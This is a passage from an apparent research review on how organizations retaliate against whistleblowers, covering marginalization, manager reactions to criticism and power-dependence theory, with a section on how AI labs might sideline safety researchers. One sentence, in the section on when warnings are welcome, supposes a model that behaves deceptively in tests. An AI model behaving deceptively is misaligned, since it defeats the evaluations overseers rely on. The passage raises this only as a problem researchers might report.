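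Park and colleagues filtered their sample in the opposite direction. They traced 143 whistleblowers and excluded those who had quit shortly before or after their disclosure, which left 72. Of those 72, 38 later left because of what happened after they disclosed. If the other 71 had all quit, then 109 of the 143, or about three-quarters, eventually left their jobs. For people who go public, marginalization often ends in losing the job.

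### How marginalization leads to resignation

Suppose the boiler engineer has gone to the compliance office and still has her job. The sequence below is a reconstruction. Surveys document most of the steps but don't establish their order.

1. **She loses access to meetings and information.** Her manager stops inviting her to design reviews. He may be punishing her. He may also want smaller meetings, or a lawyer may have advised him to keep her away from the matter under investigation.
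2. **She loses allies.** Colleagues stop asking for her advice, perhaps because they have seen how the manager treats her or perhaps because they are busy. Some of the distance may be her own doing. *The Social Aftershocks of Voice*, which combined two experiments with a daily study of co-workers, found that prohibitive voice makes the speaker anxious about where she stands with others and that this anxiety affects how she behaves towards them afterwards.
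3. **Her work gets worse.** She hears about a changed specification two weeks late and has to redo her drawings. She is also sleeping badly and spending her evenings on a written complaint. But good engineers have bad quarters for all sorts of reasons.
4. **She gets a poor appraisal.** Her drawings were late and had mistakes in them, so the rating is accurate.
5. **She resigns.** The company records a voluntary departure, and she may well have found a better job.

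The fourth step makes it hardest to establish what happened. A new manager who knew nothing about her complaint might give her the same rating in good faith. The rating would still be a result of retaliation, because her exclusion from meetings caused the late drawings. Comparing her with colleagues whose work was equally late wouldn't reveal this, since they might get the same rating.

The number of setbacks makes the case for retaliation look stronger than it is, because the setbacks aren't independent. If they were, and each of five had an even chance of being innocent, the chance that all five were innocent would be only about 3%. But once an employee is left out of design reviews, weaker work and a worse rating are likely to follow, whatever the reason for leaving her out. Most of the case therefore depends on the first setback, which is usually the least documented.

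Bystanders may not recognize the milder steps as retaliation either. In the trade survey *Preventing Retaliation in the Workplace*, 80% of respondents said termination could be retaliatory if it resulted from reporting misconduct, but only 64% said the same of a change in work location. Only 39% recognized all 14 listed actions as potentially retaliatory.

The engineer's relationship with her manager will probably suffer. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* found that both men and women who suffered retaliation had worse relationships with their supervisors. Among women, but not men, retaliation was also associated with deciding to blow the whistle again, this time to outsiders. An employer who tries to quiet a critic by freezing her out may therefore prompt her to go to a regulator.

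### When does a resignation count as a dismissal?

Constructive dismissal is a resignation that the law treats as a dismissal because the employer made the job intolerable. American courts generally ask whether a reasonable person in the employee's position would have felt forced to resign. Marginalization fits this test badly, because no single missed meeting is intolerable and the slights may be spread over a year. The company can argue that conditions were bearable if the engineer stays for that year, or that she gave nobody a chance to put things right if she leaves after a month.

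A Norwegian case shows how an employer can take away an employee's work without eliminating the job. *Whistleblowing and its consequences* describes a man who reported the coercive treatment of patients at a health organization, first internally and then to outsiders when it didn't stop. After retaliating in other ways, his employer told him to move to a job with no work assignments and dismissed him when he refused. He sued for unjust dismissal and lost in several courts, even though an external investigation had supported his claims. If he had accepted the new job and resigned a few months later, he would have had to prove both that he was forced to resign and that he had been treated unfairly.

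The most common penalty may not be illegal. Under the law that protects American federal whistleblowers, an employee has to prove that her disclosure was a "contributing factor" in a personnel action, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* explains. That is easier than proving it was the only reason, but the action must be something like a transfer, a rating or a significant change in duties. If her colleagues simply stop talking to her, she has no personnel action to challenge. The Merit Systems Protection Board points out that retaliatory personnel actions are illegal but other forms of unpleasantness are not.

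### Casting the whistleblower as unstable

Some employers respond to a complaint by questioning the complainant's state of mind. The organizational researchers Kate Kenny, Marianna Fotaki and Stacey Scriver interviewed 22 whistleblowers in the United States and Europe. One was a senior risk executive at a British bank, whom they call Peter, who had repeatedly warned about a dangerous sales culture. He came back from a holiday to find that the bank had made him redundant. The bank then had its own audit firm write a report, ostensibly about the practices he had described. By his account, the report was mostly about him and concluded that he was unreasonable and overly emotional.

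Retaliation can produce the symptoms that an employer then cites. Peter said that in the following months he drank heavily, couldn't sleep and couldn't think straight. Another interviewee, "Tudor", became depressed and believed that his bank had sent him to medical experts to help its legal case. Kenny, Fotaki and Scriver write that a whistleblower who sues may need to show psychological harm to prove damages, but that evidence of this harm makes him look like an unreliable witness. Several interviewees said they hid any anger or distress for this reason, and some would discuss their mental health only off the record.

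These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and their employers might tell the stories differently. A company may be sincerely worried about an employee who is visibly unwell, and some people who report real wrongdoing are hard to work with. The researchers found many of their interviewees through advocacy groups and whistleblower networks, so the interviews show how the tactic works but not how often employers use it. MSPB's survey gives a rough idea of how common the most formal version is. Of the federal employees who perceived a reprisal or threat in 2010, 6.1% said it included a compulsory fitness-for-duty exam. Calling someone "difficult" or "emotional" in a meeting is presumably much more common.

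### Effects on health and careers

Health problems are common among whistleblowers who have suffered retaliation. *The Negative Health Effects of External Whistleblowing* cites a 1989 survey of 161 whistleblowers in which 31% had received psychological counselling and 26% had consulted a doctor. It also describes interviews with 42 external whistleblowers by the Horuragi Foundation, a Korean support group. Some of them had experienced divorce, severe money problems or suicidal feelings. Beri and Baker mention a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

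None of these figures comes with a comparison group, so they don't show how much of the harm retaliation caused. Finding out that your employer is cheating patients is stressful even without retaliation, and so is a lawsuit that lasts for years. People who approach a support group are also likely to be worse off than those who don't. Still, the Norwegian whistleblower's severe physical and psychological symptoms appeared as the way he was treated came to resemble bullying. Bjørkelo, in *Workplace bullying after whistleblowing*, advises clinicians to balance such a patient's need to keep retelling the story against the need to treat possible depression and trauma.

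Career effects vary more than the health studies might suggest. Beri and Baker judged that whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% of the 30 whistleblowers they studied, made little or no difference to 23–40% and helped 17–30%. Fame probably explains some of the benefit, since a well-known whistleblower can write a book or work as a campaigner. An engineer whose manager has quietly sidelined her doesn't get those opportunities, and has to explain a poor appraisal to her next employer.

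### What marginalization could look like at an AI lab

None of these studies covered AI labs, so what follows is inference. Managers at a frontier lab can withhold several things a safety researcher depends on without changing her title or salary.

A lab can marginalize a safety researcher by limiting her access to computing power. If her experiments keep dropping to the back of the queue, she will have few results to show at her next review. Managers could say that a product launch needed the chips, and this will often be true. When Jan Leike complained that his team at OpenAI was short of computing power, he blamed the company's priorities and did not describe the shortage as a punishment.

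Access to models matters just as much. Testing a model for dangerous behavior before its release requires access to unreleased versions, sometimes with their safeguards switched off. Labs have good security reasons to limit this access. But unlike the boiler engineer, who could still inspect a boiler, a researcher who loses access loses the means of finding further problems. Her next warning will rest on weaker evidence and be easier to dismiss.

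Labs can also delay approval for publication, and a paper that stays in review for eight months may be out of date when it appears. The lab may just be protecting trade secrets, but the delay makes the researcher's job less pleasant and also makes it harder for her to leave, since she has less to show other employers. Finally, the lab can exclude her from the meetings that decide whether a model is ready to launch. She might then learn of a decision too late to object, although the lab could reasonably say that it can decide faster with fewer people in the room.

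In one respect, marginalization may be easier to prove at a lab than elsewhere, because computing quotas, access permissions and publication reviews usually leave dated electronic records. An investigator could check whether a researcher's allocation fell in the week after she raised a concern, and whether the allocations of colleagues on similar projects fell too. That would be much better evidence than anyone is likely to have about design reviews at a boiler company. But the lab holds the records, and a researcher who copied them before leaving might give it a legitimate reason to dismiss her.

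## How do managers judge employees who raise concerns?

Managers tend to give lower ratings to employees who question existing policy than to those who defend it, and are less willing to adopt the critics' ideas. They also seem to reward proposals for improvement more than warnings. But their reactions vary a lot with who is speaking, who else is listening and how secure the manager feels.

Poor appraisals were among the most common penalties that federal whistleblowers reported to the MSPB. Researchers who study employee voice examine how managers rate employees who speak up, partly through experiments.

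### Challenging a policy or defending it

For his 2012 paper, Burris ran two experiments and a field study of 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. In the field study, managers who challenged policy tended to get lower performance ratings, while those who supported it tended to get higher ones. This doesn't prove that challenging policy lowered the ratings. A manager whose restaurant is losing money has more reason to question the chain's policies, and her supervisor has good reason to rate her poorly.

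In the first experiment, Burris asked 45 MBA students, executive MBA students and working professionals to play a manager. They read material in which an employee either challenged existing practice or supported it. According to a summary in the Institute for PR's *Upward Communication*, participants considered the challenger less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer, and were less likely to accept the challenger's idea. Because the employee was fictional, a restaurant's poor performance could not explain the difference.

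In the other experiment, Burris had 51 teams of four undergraduates play the managers of a small bookstore chain and decide how to supply a new music department. Again, students who challenged got lower performance ratings and less support for their suggestions.

The three studies are better evidence that the penalty exists than of how large it is. In a sample of 281, a correlation of just 0.12 is statistically significant by the usual test, even though it would explain little more than 1% of the variation in ratings. In the experiment with 45 people, if half read each version, the two groups' ratings had to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance, so an experiment this small detects a modest effect only when chance has exaggerated it. There may also be some selective reporting. When Burris described an early version of the paper to UT Austin, it had three experiments,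 one more than he published. Authors often cut a study for length, but if the missing experiment found nothing, the published results look too strong.

Turning down an idea is also a much weaker sign of hostility than doubting someone's loyalty. Most suggestions fail, even polite ones. According to UT Austin's article, Dell's staff had submitted more than 4,800 ideas through a company website, and Dell had used about 150 (3%). A manager who chose a policy also presumably thought it was good, so he will naturally need more persuading to drop it than to keep it. The loyalty ratings are harder to excuse. The boiler engineer may want the pressure tests back because she cares about the company and thinks a burst boiler would ruin it, but her manager could still take her criticism as a sign that she isn't on his side.

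### Why managers feel threatened

Burris treated perceived loyalty and threat as mediators, or intermediate steps between the remark and the rating. In this account, when an employee questions a policy, her manager starts to see her as disloyal or threatening, so he rates her work lower. Burris's results fit this account, but the same participants gave all the ratings, so a general dislike of the challenger could have produced both the impression of disloyalty and the low rating.

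In a more recent paper, Troy Smith and colleagues followed real managers over time, which helps a little. NC State's press release *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes a study of 143 managers on professional MBA courses in China and 266 of their employees. Both groups completed three surveys over six weeks. The managers saw employees who used challenging voice as threats to their leadership and were less inclined to empower them, which roughly means giving them more autonomy and a say in decisions. The researchers found the same pattern in an experiment where 528 American adults imagined leading a company and were randomly assigned descriptions of an employee.

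The outcome in these studies is closer to marginalization than a performance rating is. A manager who gives a critic less autonomy than her colleagues may not think of it as punishment. He might just feel more comfortable giving the interesting project to someone who shares his goals, and the managers in the study tended to see employees who supported them as sharing their goals. The effect on the critic could be much the same as if he had meant to punish her.

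Some managers are more easily threatened than others. In *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel (2014) studied managerial self-efficacy, which is managers' belief that they can do what people expect of a manager. In their field study, managers who doubted themselves asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, the researchers made some participants doubt their ability as managers. These participants also asked for less input, gave harsher evaluations of an employee who spoke up, and were less willing to use the employee's suggestions.

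Fast and colleagues attribute this to ego defensiveness. A manager who already suspects that he isn't up to the job hears "this procedure has a flaw" as "you should have noticed this flaw". He can protect himself by deciding that the employee is difficult or doesn't understand the business. The experiment matters because the field study alone would allow other explanations, such as that a manager might lose confidence because his team never tells him anything.

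Managers can doubt themselves without being incompetent. A capable manager may be very insecure in his first month, and a poor one may be so confident that he happily invites criticism and then ignores it. An executive at an AI lab might feel insecure because he can't personally check a safety researcher's technical claim, although none of these studies tested this idea.

An insecure manager may also have few critics to rate because his employees have learned to keep quiet. UT Austin's article cites a study by James Detert in which only 51% of employees at a large multinational said they felt safe speaking up most of the time. Field studies of ratings therefore mostly cover remarks that employees judged safe enough to make, and probably understate how badly managers would react to the ones employees withhold.

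### Speaking in front of other people

Managers can react much worse to criticism raised in a meeting than to the same criticism raised in their office. Isaakyan and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping It Between Us*, compared public voice, which other people witness, with private voice, which only the manager hears. Across five studies, managers endorsed public voice less. Endorsing an idea here means taking it seriously, supporting it or passing it on.

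The explanation they tested is image threat, a manager's worry that a remark will make him look bad in front of others. If the boiler engineer tells her manager privately that he shipped a batch without a pressure test, he can fix the problem without anyone else learning of his mistake. If she says it in a design review, agreeing with her means admitting the mistake in front of eight colleagues, so he may defend his decision before considering whether she is right.

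Whether an employee spoke up in public or in private made the most difference when the employee and manager had a weak relationship. A manager who trusts the engineer will probably assume she spoke up in the meeting because the topic came up there. If he barely knows her, he may suspect that she wanted an audience.

The evidence is mixed on whether employees who get on well with their boss can safely criticize him. One University of Notre Dame researcher told the university's Mendoza School of Business that leaders were no more receptive to challenging messages from employees with whom they felt they had a strong relationship, and that employees who felt close to their leaders were no more likely to send such messages. The researchers had expected both effects. Their results don't directly contradict those of Isaakyan and colleagues, because a good relationship could limit the harm of giving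 a warning in front of others without making the warning itself more welcome.

Private criticism can make retaliation harder to prove. An employee who alleges retaliation usually has to show that the manager knew what she had said, and a conversation with no witnesses is easy to deny or remember differently. A short email afterwards would leave a dated record without adding an audience. Criticism can be "public" in the sense this research uses without leaving the company. A message in a company-wide chat channel could easily threaten a manager's image more than a remark in a meeting, since far more people can see whether he replies.

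Isaakyan and colleagues measured whether managers endorsed an idea, but winning the manager's endorsement is only one reason to raise an idea in public. An employee whose manager has rejected her warning in private may want to alert colleagues who could be affected, or to reach a more senior manager. She may do so even if she expects her own manager to react worse.

### Evidence that speaking up can pay

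Other studies have found that managers reward employees who speak up. Whiting, Podsakoff and Pierce (2008) found that raters viewed these employees more favorably. But Seibert, Kraimer and Crant (2001) surveyed 180 full-time employees and their supervisors and found that employees who spoke up more had made less progress in salary and promotions over the previous two years.

These studies didn't separate warnings from proposals, which might explain some of the disagreement. Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, combined the results of earlier studies and looked at both kinds. Promotive voice (proposals) was positively associated with job performance, and prohibitive voice (warnings) was negatively associated with it. So an employee who proposes a second test rig will on average have better ratings than one who objects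 that the company shipped an untested batch.

The meta-analysis also gives a reason to distrust the more positive studies. When Chamberlin and colleagues combined the two kinds of constructive voice, they found a moderate positive association with job performance. But the association was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for how well employees did their assigned tasks and how much they helped out beyond them. Good engineers may be more likely to speak up, perhaps because they notice more or feel more secure. Their good ratings would then come from their engineering, and a junior colleague who copied their outspokenness might not benefit.

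The negative association for prohibitive voice needs the same caution. Managers may mark people down for warning them, but employees in badly run teams also have more to warn about, and those teams are likely to perform poorly. Burris's experiments give some reason to think part of the penalty is real, though they compared challenging with supportive voice rather than warnings with proposals.

Some of the disagreement may come from whom researchers ask about voice. In *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (2013), Burris, Detert and Romney compared employees' and managers' accounts of how much the employees spoke up. Employees who reported speaking up more than their managers said they did tended to get worse performance ratings and were more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily. The effect of voice therefore seems to depend on whether the manager notices it and recognizes it as a contribution.

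This has at least two possible explanations. The boiler engineer might believe she has raised the pressure test five times, while her manager remembers one useful comment and four interruptions. The manager would then give her no credit for trying to help and some blame for being a nuisance. The second explanation has nothing to do with retaliation. Some employees may overrate everything about themselves, including how much they speak up, and their managers may rate them lower because their work is worse than they think.

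Still, the study deserves attention because it measures involuntary turnover, a real loss, rather than students' ratings of imaginary employees. The turnover data show that managers and these employees disagreed about how much the employees were contributing, but they can't show that anyone lost a job because of what they said.

### When is a warning welcome?

*Effects of Message, Source, and Context on Evaluations of Employee Voice Behavior* (Whiting et al., 2012) describes three laboratory studies of how employees who speak up are judged. The studies varied features of the speaker (expertise and trustworthiness), the message (whether it recommended a solution and whether its tone was positive or negative) and the setting (when the employee spoke up and whether the organization had a norm of speaking up or of keeping quiet). At least one feature of each affected how participants rated the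 speaker's performance. Offering a solution, being trusted and speaking up at a good time all improved the ratings.

Most of these effects were indirect. Participants gave better ratings when they liked the speaker, believed the speaker wanted to help, or thought the remark was constructive. This helps explain why offering a solution matters. An engineer who says "We shipped without the test, and I can have the rig free by Thursday" makes the same accusation as one who says only "We shipped without the test", but the offer saves the manager work and makes it harder to suspect that the engineer just wants to embarrass someone.

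Smith and colleagues found something similar for practical help. In both of their studies, challenging voice didn't make leaders feel threatened if the employee also did a lot to help them, for instance by sharing a heavy workload. Bradley Kirkman, one of the researchers, told NC State that helpful behavior lets employees raise concerns "without fear of blowback". That seems too strong. The studies measured whether leaders felt threatened and whether they empowered the employee, and leaders can punish people without feeling threatened. The advice also means employees have to earn the right to point out a problem by doing extra work, which seems unfair if the problem is dangerous.

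Combining a warning with good news may not help either. KaiNexus, a software company, describes a talk by Burris on four studies of how employees frame their ideas. Employees tended to present an idea as both an opportunity and a way to avoid a threat, even though the mixture was less effective than either alone. The best choice depended on the manager. "Prevention-focused" managers, who mainly want to avoid mistakes, should respond better to a plain warning, while managers who mainly want to win should respond better to an opportunity. A vendor's summary of a talk is weaker evidence than a published paper.

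Much of this advice is hard for safety staff at AI labs to follow. A researcher may find that a model behaves deceptively in tests without knowing how to fix it. If managers only welcome problems that come with solutions, they will hear least about the problems nobody knows how to solve, which may be the most serious ones. Timing is also difficult because a researcher can't report how a finished model behaves until it is nearly finished, and by then the company may have announced a launch date. A warning about the training plan six months earlier would be more convenient but would rest on much weaker evidence.

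### Repeating the same warning

Studies usually count how often an employee speaks up and ignore whether she keeps raising the same problem. In *Expanding our Understanding of Constructive Voice*, Newton (2018) argues that this repetition matters. He distinguishes "patrolling", warning about many different problems, from "alarming", warning repeatedly about one or a few. He suggests that people may come to see the second kind of employee as an alarmist and stop listening to her. But he also considers the possibility that managers give in so that she will stop.

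Newton developed survey questions for these types and used them in a field study of 251 employees at an insurance company and a manufacturing facility. He reports that supervisors' and coworkers' reactions varied by type. Neither workplace resembled an AI lab, but the distinction fits a safety specialist's job unusually well, because someone who works on monitoring AI agents will mostly have warnings about that subject. Tomek Korbak's account of warning OpenAI for months fits the pattern Newton calls "alarming," whether or not the warnings had anything to do with his dismissal.

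An employee who has raised a serious problem without success may seem obsessive if she raises it again, but if she drops it, her manager may conclude that it wasn't very important. Her credibility can also suffer when the company does act on her warning. If nothing bad happens afterward, the manager can't easily tell whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary. After several such warnings, he may remember only that she keeps predicting disasters that don't occur.

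Even when a manager accepts an employee's idea, her colleagues may react badly. *My manager endorsed my coworkers' voice* (Poulton, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combined an experiment with a field study and found that employees who saw a manager endorse a coworker's idea became more confident that speaking up was worthwhile, and so spoke up more themselves. But they also felt threatened, which led them to avoid work in counterproductive ways, especially if they were prone to anxiety.

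### From a low rating to a reprisal

Participants who give a low rating to an imaginary employee in a vignette, a short written scenario, haven't retaliated against anyone. They have little at stake, which may make them less careful than real managers, but they also have no decision of their own to defend. A manager whose bonus depends on shipping boilers has a much stronger motive to silence an engineer who raises concerns about them than an MBA student has to mark down a character in a case study. It's hard to say whether the difference in care or the difference in motive matters more.

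A lower rating may barely affect an employee or may end their job, depending on how the company uses ratings. Suppose that a company dismisses the lowest-rated tenth of its staff each year, that ratings follow a bell curve, and that criticizing a policy lowers an employee's rating by 0.3 standard deviations, a number invented for this example. An otherwise average employee's risk of dismissal would rise from 10% to about 16%. At a company that uses ratings only to decide who gets a small bonus, the same drop would hardly matter. A modest bias in the experiments therefore can't be translated directly into a rate of retaliation.

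Most of this research also concerns routine matters, such as how to run a restaurant or stock a music department. A warning about a serious danger might be received better, because a sensible manager would want to know, or much worse, because acting on it could cost far more and admitting the problem could expose the company to lawsuits. A supervisor also usually doesn't decide alone what happens to an employee who raises something that serious. Executives and lawyers will probably get involved, and they may care more about the company's legal position than about whether the employee seemed loyal in a meeting.

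Critics in industrial relations, a field that studies conflicts of interest between employers and workers, object more fundamentally that voice researchers recognize speaking up only when it serves management. The Field Guide, an online guide to research on psychological safety, notes that Morrison's review reports this complaint at length. The studies do mostly examine how managers respond to ideas meant to help the organization. A safety researcher who asks a lab to delay a profitable model for the public's sake may be asking it to accept a loss, and a manager could understand and believe her but still not want her to raise the concern.

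## When do organizations retaliate?

The main theory is that organizations retaliate to protect practices they depend on. This is plausible, but researchers have rarely measured that dependence. Surveys give clearer evidence that whistleblowers suffer more retaliation when other people at work don't support them.

### Power as dependence

The theory comes from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that A has power over B to the extent that B depends on A. B's dependence is greater the more B wants something that A controls, and smaller the more easily B could get it elsewhere. If $P_{ab}$ is A's power over B and $D_{ba}$ is B's dependence on A, then

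$$P_{ab} = D_{ba} \quad \text{and} \quad P_{ba} = D_{ab}$$

If A is the boiler company and B is its engineer, the company's power advantage is $P_{ab} - P_{ba}$. The engineer needs her salary, and if no other firm nearby hires boiler engineers, she depends heavily on the company. The company needs her designs, but if it could replace her within a month, it depends on her only a little. In that case, the company has a large advantage. Emerson gave no units and left the exact formula for dependence to later research, so the equations help identify the stronger party but can't be used to calculate the size of its advantage.

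Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance one party could overcome in the other. The stronger party may never have to use its power. If the engineer expects to lose her job over the pressure tests, she may keep quiet, and the company has nobody to punish. She might even persuade herself that the tests were always excessive. Emerson called this cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. A company with enormous power over its staff could therefore have a very low rate of retaliation.

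He also listed four ways an unequal relationship can become more equal. The engineer could come to care less about what the company gives her, or find another employer who offers it. The company could come to value her work more, or lose its other sources of that work, for instance because her colleagues refuse to take it over.

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied similar reasoning to organizations and the resources they need from outside. Near and Miceli drew on both works for their 1985 model of whistleblowing, and extended the idea from dependence on people to dependence on practices. Their example is a multinational that can open sales offices in a foreign country only by bribing officials there. If the company can't find a legal substitute for the bribes, it will resist giving them up. Near and Miceli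 suggested giving jobs to the officials' children instead, though that might well count as bribery today.

### Core and peripheral practices

A practice is core if the organization needs it and has no good substitute, and peripheral if the organization could easily drop it. Skipping the pressure test is core if the boiler company can't meet its delivery dates any other way. If a foreman at the same plant dumps waste solvent behind the building because he can't be bothered to drive to the disposal site, the dumping is peripheral, since the company could stop it immediately. If Near and Miceli are right, the company will be more willing to stop the dumping than to resume the tests, and less likely to punish someone for reporting the dumping than for reporting the skipped tests.

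A company could keep skipping the test and ignore the engineer without punishing her, though. Near and Miceli suggest that it might still retaliate, either to draw public attention away from the complaint by attacking her credibility or to make an example of her. They also cite the sociologist Deena Weinstein's view that an organization is more likely to punish or silence a whistleblower when the threat is greater.

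Dependence could give the company a motive to silence her. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that skipping the test saves the company $2 million compared with its best legal alternative, and that getting caught would cost $10 million. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected cost is $1 million, so a company that cares only about money will keep skipping the test. If the engineer's complaint raises the chance to 40%, the expected cost becomes $4 million and the company should stop. But if it could silence her and bring the chance back down to 10%, it would be $1 million better off continuing than stopping.

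If skipping the test saved 20 million, the company would keep skipping it whatever she did, and silencing her would be worth 3 million. If it saved only half a million, the company would gain nothing by silencing her, because it would have had reason to stop before she complained. So the motive to silence her grows with the company's dependence on skipping the test, up to a point. Beyond that point, the motive depends on how much her complaint raises the expected cost of getting caught.

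These numbers hold only if punishment works. If firing the engineer sends her straight to the safety inspectorate, it increases the danger, and the company would do better to promote her or buy a second test rig. Near and Miceli also point out that the prospect of publicity can turn a practice from an asset into a liability. If an employee warns a company that its product may injure people, the company might halt production to avoid the lawsuits that would follow if she told outsiders. High dependence therefore gives an organization a reason to contain a complaint, but the organization may choose a response other than punishment.

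The risk of retaliation also depends on whether the company or an individual manager relies on the wrongdoing. The company may be able to afford a second test rig, but if the production manager's bonus depends on this quarter's deliveries, he has a strong motive to retaliate over a practice that the company could easily give up. A company may also protect a powerful wrongdoer even when it doesn't need the wrongdoing. If a sales director who brings in half the orders falsifies his expenses, the company may protect him to keep those orders.

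### Evidence from a military base

Two of the main tests come from a large American military base. *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (2004), by Near, Rehg and colleagues, analyzed a survey of the base's employees. The type of wrongdoing was significantly related to how comprehensive the retaliation was, what the wrongdoing cost and how good the evidence for it was. This fits the theory, because an organization will depend on some kinds of wrongdoing more than others, but it would also fit many other theories. Sexual harassment and theft, for example, differ in who commits them, who suffers and how embarrassing they are, though the organization presumably needs neither.

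*Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing*, a study of management accountants, found no relationship between the type of wrongdoing and retaliation. It focused on financial fraud, so the types of wrongdoing may have been too similar to show a difference. Either way, the result from the military base may not hold elsewhere.

The other test is *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (Rehg and colleagues, 2008). According to INFORMS, which publishes the journal, the base had 9,900 employees, about two-thirds of them civilians. Of the 3,288 who replied, 37% (about 1,200 people) said they had seen wrongdoing in the past year. The two papers share authors and cover the same seven types of wrongdoing, so they probably used the same survey and don't count as independent evidence.

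Rehg and colleagues used structural equation modeling, which estimates several relationships at once, to see what went with more severe retaliation. Women reported more retaliation than men, and different factors were statistically significant for each:

| Factor | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of support from others | Significant | Significant |
| Whistleblower's low power | Significant | Not significant |
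| Serious wrongdoing | Not significant | Significant |
| Direct effect of the wrongdoing on the whistleblower | Not significant | Significant |

This result is hard to explain if seriousness measures how much an organization depends on a practice, because that dependence should matter whether a man or a woman complains. The difference may arise because men and women reported different things. If women more often reported harassment or discrimination against themselves, the direct effect on them would vary more and be easier to detect. The nonsignificant result for men also doesn't rule out an effect too small for this survey to find.

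Another problem with the measure of seriousness is that, according to INFORMS, it included the wrongdoer's power. If a woman suffered severe retaliation after reporting a senior officer's serious misconduct, the result can't show whether the misconduct or the officer's rank mattered more.

An experiment supports the finding that power protects men better than women. Whistleblower Network News' *Research Points to Gender Disparities in Whistleblower Retaliation* describes how participants reacted to identically worded moral objections from "Kate" and "Kevin". Power helped protect Kevin from retaliation, but Kate faced more backlash even when participants believed she had power. One participant called her "a petulant little child". The objections were mostly about morally ambiguous issues, so the results may apply less to reports of clear wrongdoing.

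### What the meta-analysis adds

Pooling many studies should help separate general patterns from the peculiarities of one base. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran combined 193 correlations from their 26 samples and concluded that contextual variables might best predict retaliation. These are features of the whistleblower's situation at work, rather than characteristics of the whistleblower or the wrongdoing. Seriousness is a characteristic of the wrongdoing, so this conclusion doesn't particularly support the idea that organizations retaliate to protect important practices.

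Their "might" is appropriate. The 193 correlations covered three outcomes: intending to report, actually reporting, and suffering retaliation. If a third of them concerned retaliation and were spread evenly across 15 possible causes, each cause would have about four samples. The real split was surely less even, so some causes probably had fewer. With so few samples, one unusual workplace could change an average considerably.

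### How directly has anyone measured dependence?

*Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, an article on a study that Miceli co-authored at Ohio State University, reports the closest thing to a direct measure of when organizations retaliate. Retaliation was more likely when stopping the wrongdoing would have harmed the company's performance, when the wrongdoing harmed the public, and when the company had not resolved the complaint. Only about 8% of respondents said they had suffered retaliation.

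Harm to performance is close to what Near and Miceli meant by dependence, although it leaves out whether the company had a substitute for the practice. The link with unresolved complaints also fits their model, in which an organization that depends on a practice will refuse to stop it and will punish whoever objects. But an employee who has suffered retaliation may conclude from it that the company had a lot to lose. To avoid this bias, researchers would need someone who doesn't know what happened to the whistleblower to estimate how much stopping the practice would hurt the company.

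Most studies measure how serious the wrongdoing is or how often it happens, but both are poor stand-ins for how much the organization depends on it. The foreman's solvent could poison a stream, which is serious, but the company doesn't need him to dump it. Suppose the company also adds ten minutes to every repair bill, and those minutes make up its whole profit on repairs. No customer loses much, but the company can't easily stop. Reporting the bills should be riskier than reporting the solvent if retaliation follows dependence, and less risky if it follows seriousness. Frequency is a slightly better measure because organizations tend to repeat what benefits them, but they also repeat things out of habit.

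Research is also unsettled on how an organization's dependence on a whistleblower affects retaliation. An early test, *Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation* (Parmerlee, Near and Jensen, 1982), found more retaliation against some complainants whom their organizations valued. Near and Miceli say the test used "crude measures" and got mixed results.

Even with a good measure, there would be a selection problem. Near and Miceli expect employees to be less willing to report a practice when they believe the organization depends on it, because they don't expect it to change. In the 2004 study of the base, observers who didn't report wrongdoing most often said they thought nothing could be done. The few people who do challenge a core practice may therefore be unusually determined or have unusually good evidence. They may provoke harsher reactions or be harder to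 attack, so comparing them with people who report peripheral practices could be misleading in either direction.

### Lack of support and external reporting

Lack of support was the only factor significantly related to retaliation among both men and women at the base. A supervisor who supports an engineer after she speaks up can give her an accurate appraisal and keep inviting her to design reviews. DEOMI's *Retaliation Risk and Protective Factors* (2024), a fact sheet from the US military's equal-opportunity training institute, also lists concerned and supportive leaders among the factors that can help prevent retaliation.

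However, common-source bias makes a lack of support hard to separate from retaliation itself. An engineer whose colleagues shun her will probably report both. The order of events is also uncertain. Colleagues may back away because they have seen the boss punish her.

The order of events matters even more when employees report externally. Many go to a regulator or journalist because their employer has already punished them, as in the corporate case studies that Near and Miceli cite. So even if external reporters suffered more retaliation than people who reported only internally, that would not by itself show that going outside provoked the employer.

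Management-Issues' *Understanding whistle-blowers* quotes Near as saying that most whistleblowers report internally first and that 80% of them stop there. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 employees who all report internally, 200 suffer retaliation before anyone goes outside. Half of those 200 then report externally, as do 100 of the other 800. The 200 external reporters are 20% of the group, which is consistent with Near's 80% figure.

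Half of the people who reported externally have suffered retaliation, four times the rate among those who didn't (12.5%, or 100 of 800), although reporting externally caused none of the retaliation in this example. Researchers who asked only whether people reported externally and whether they suffered retaliation couldn't distinguish this from a case in which every reprisal followed a call to a journalist.

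The 2008 study tested this possibility by treating external reporting as a result of retaliation, and found the link among women but not men. That doesn't prove which came first either, because researchers modeling survey answers usually have to assume a direction. Both effects probably occur. An employer may punish an engineer for an internal complaint, which prompts her to go to the inspectorate, and then treat her more harshly when the inspectorate calls. The seriousness of the problem could also contribute to both retaliation and external reporting, because employees have more reason to report a dangerous practice to outsiders and employers have more reason to fear the exposure. The most useful evidence would be the dates when an employee first complained, when her treatment changed and when she went outside.

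### Anger and self-justification

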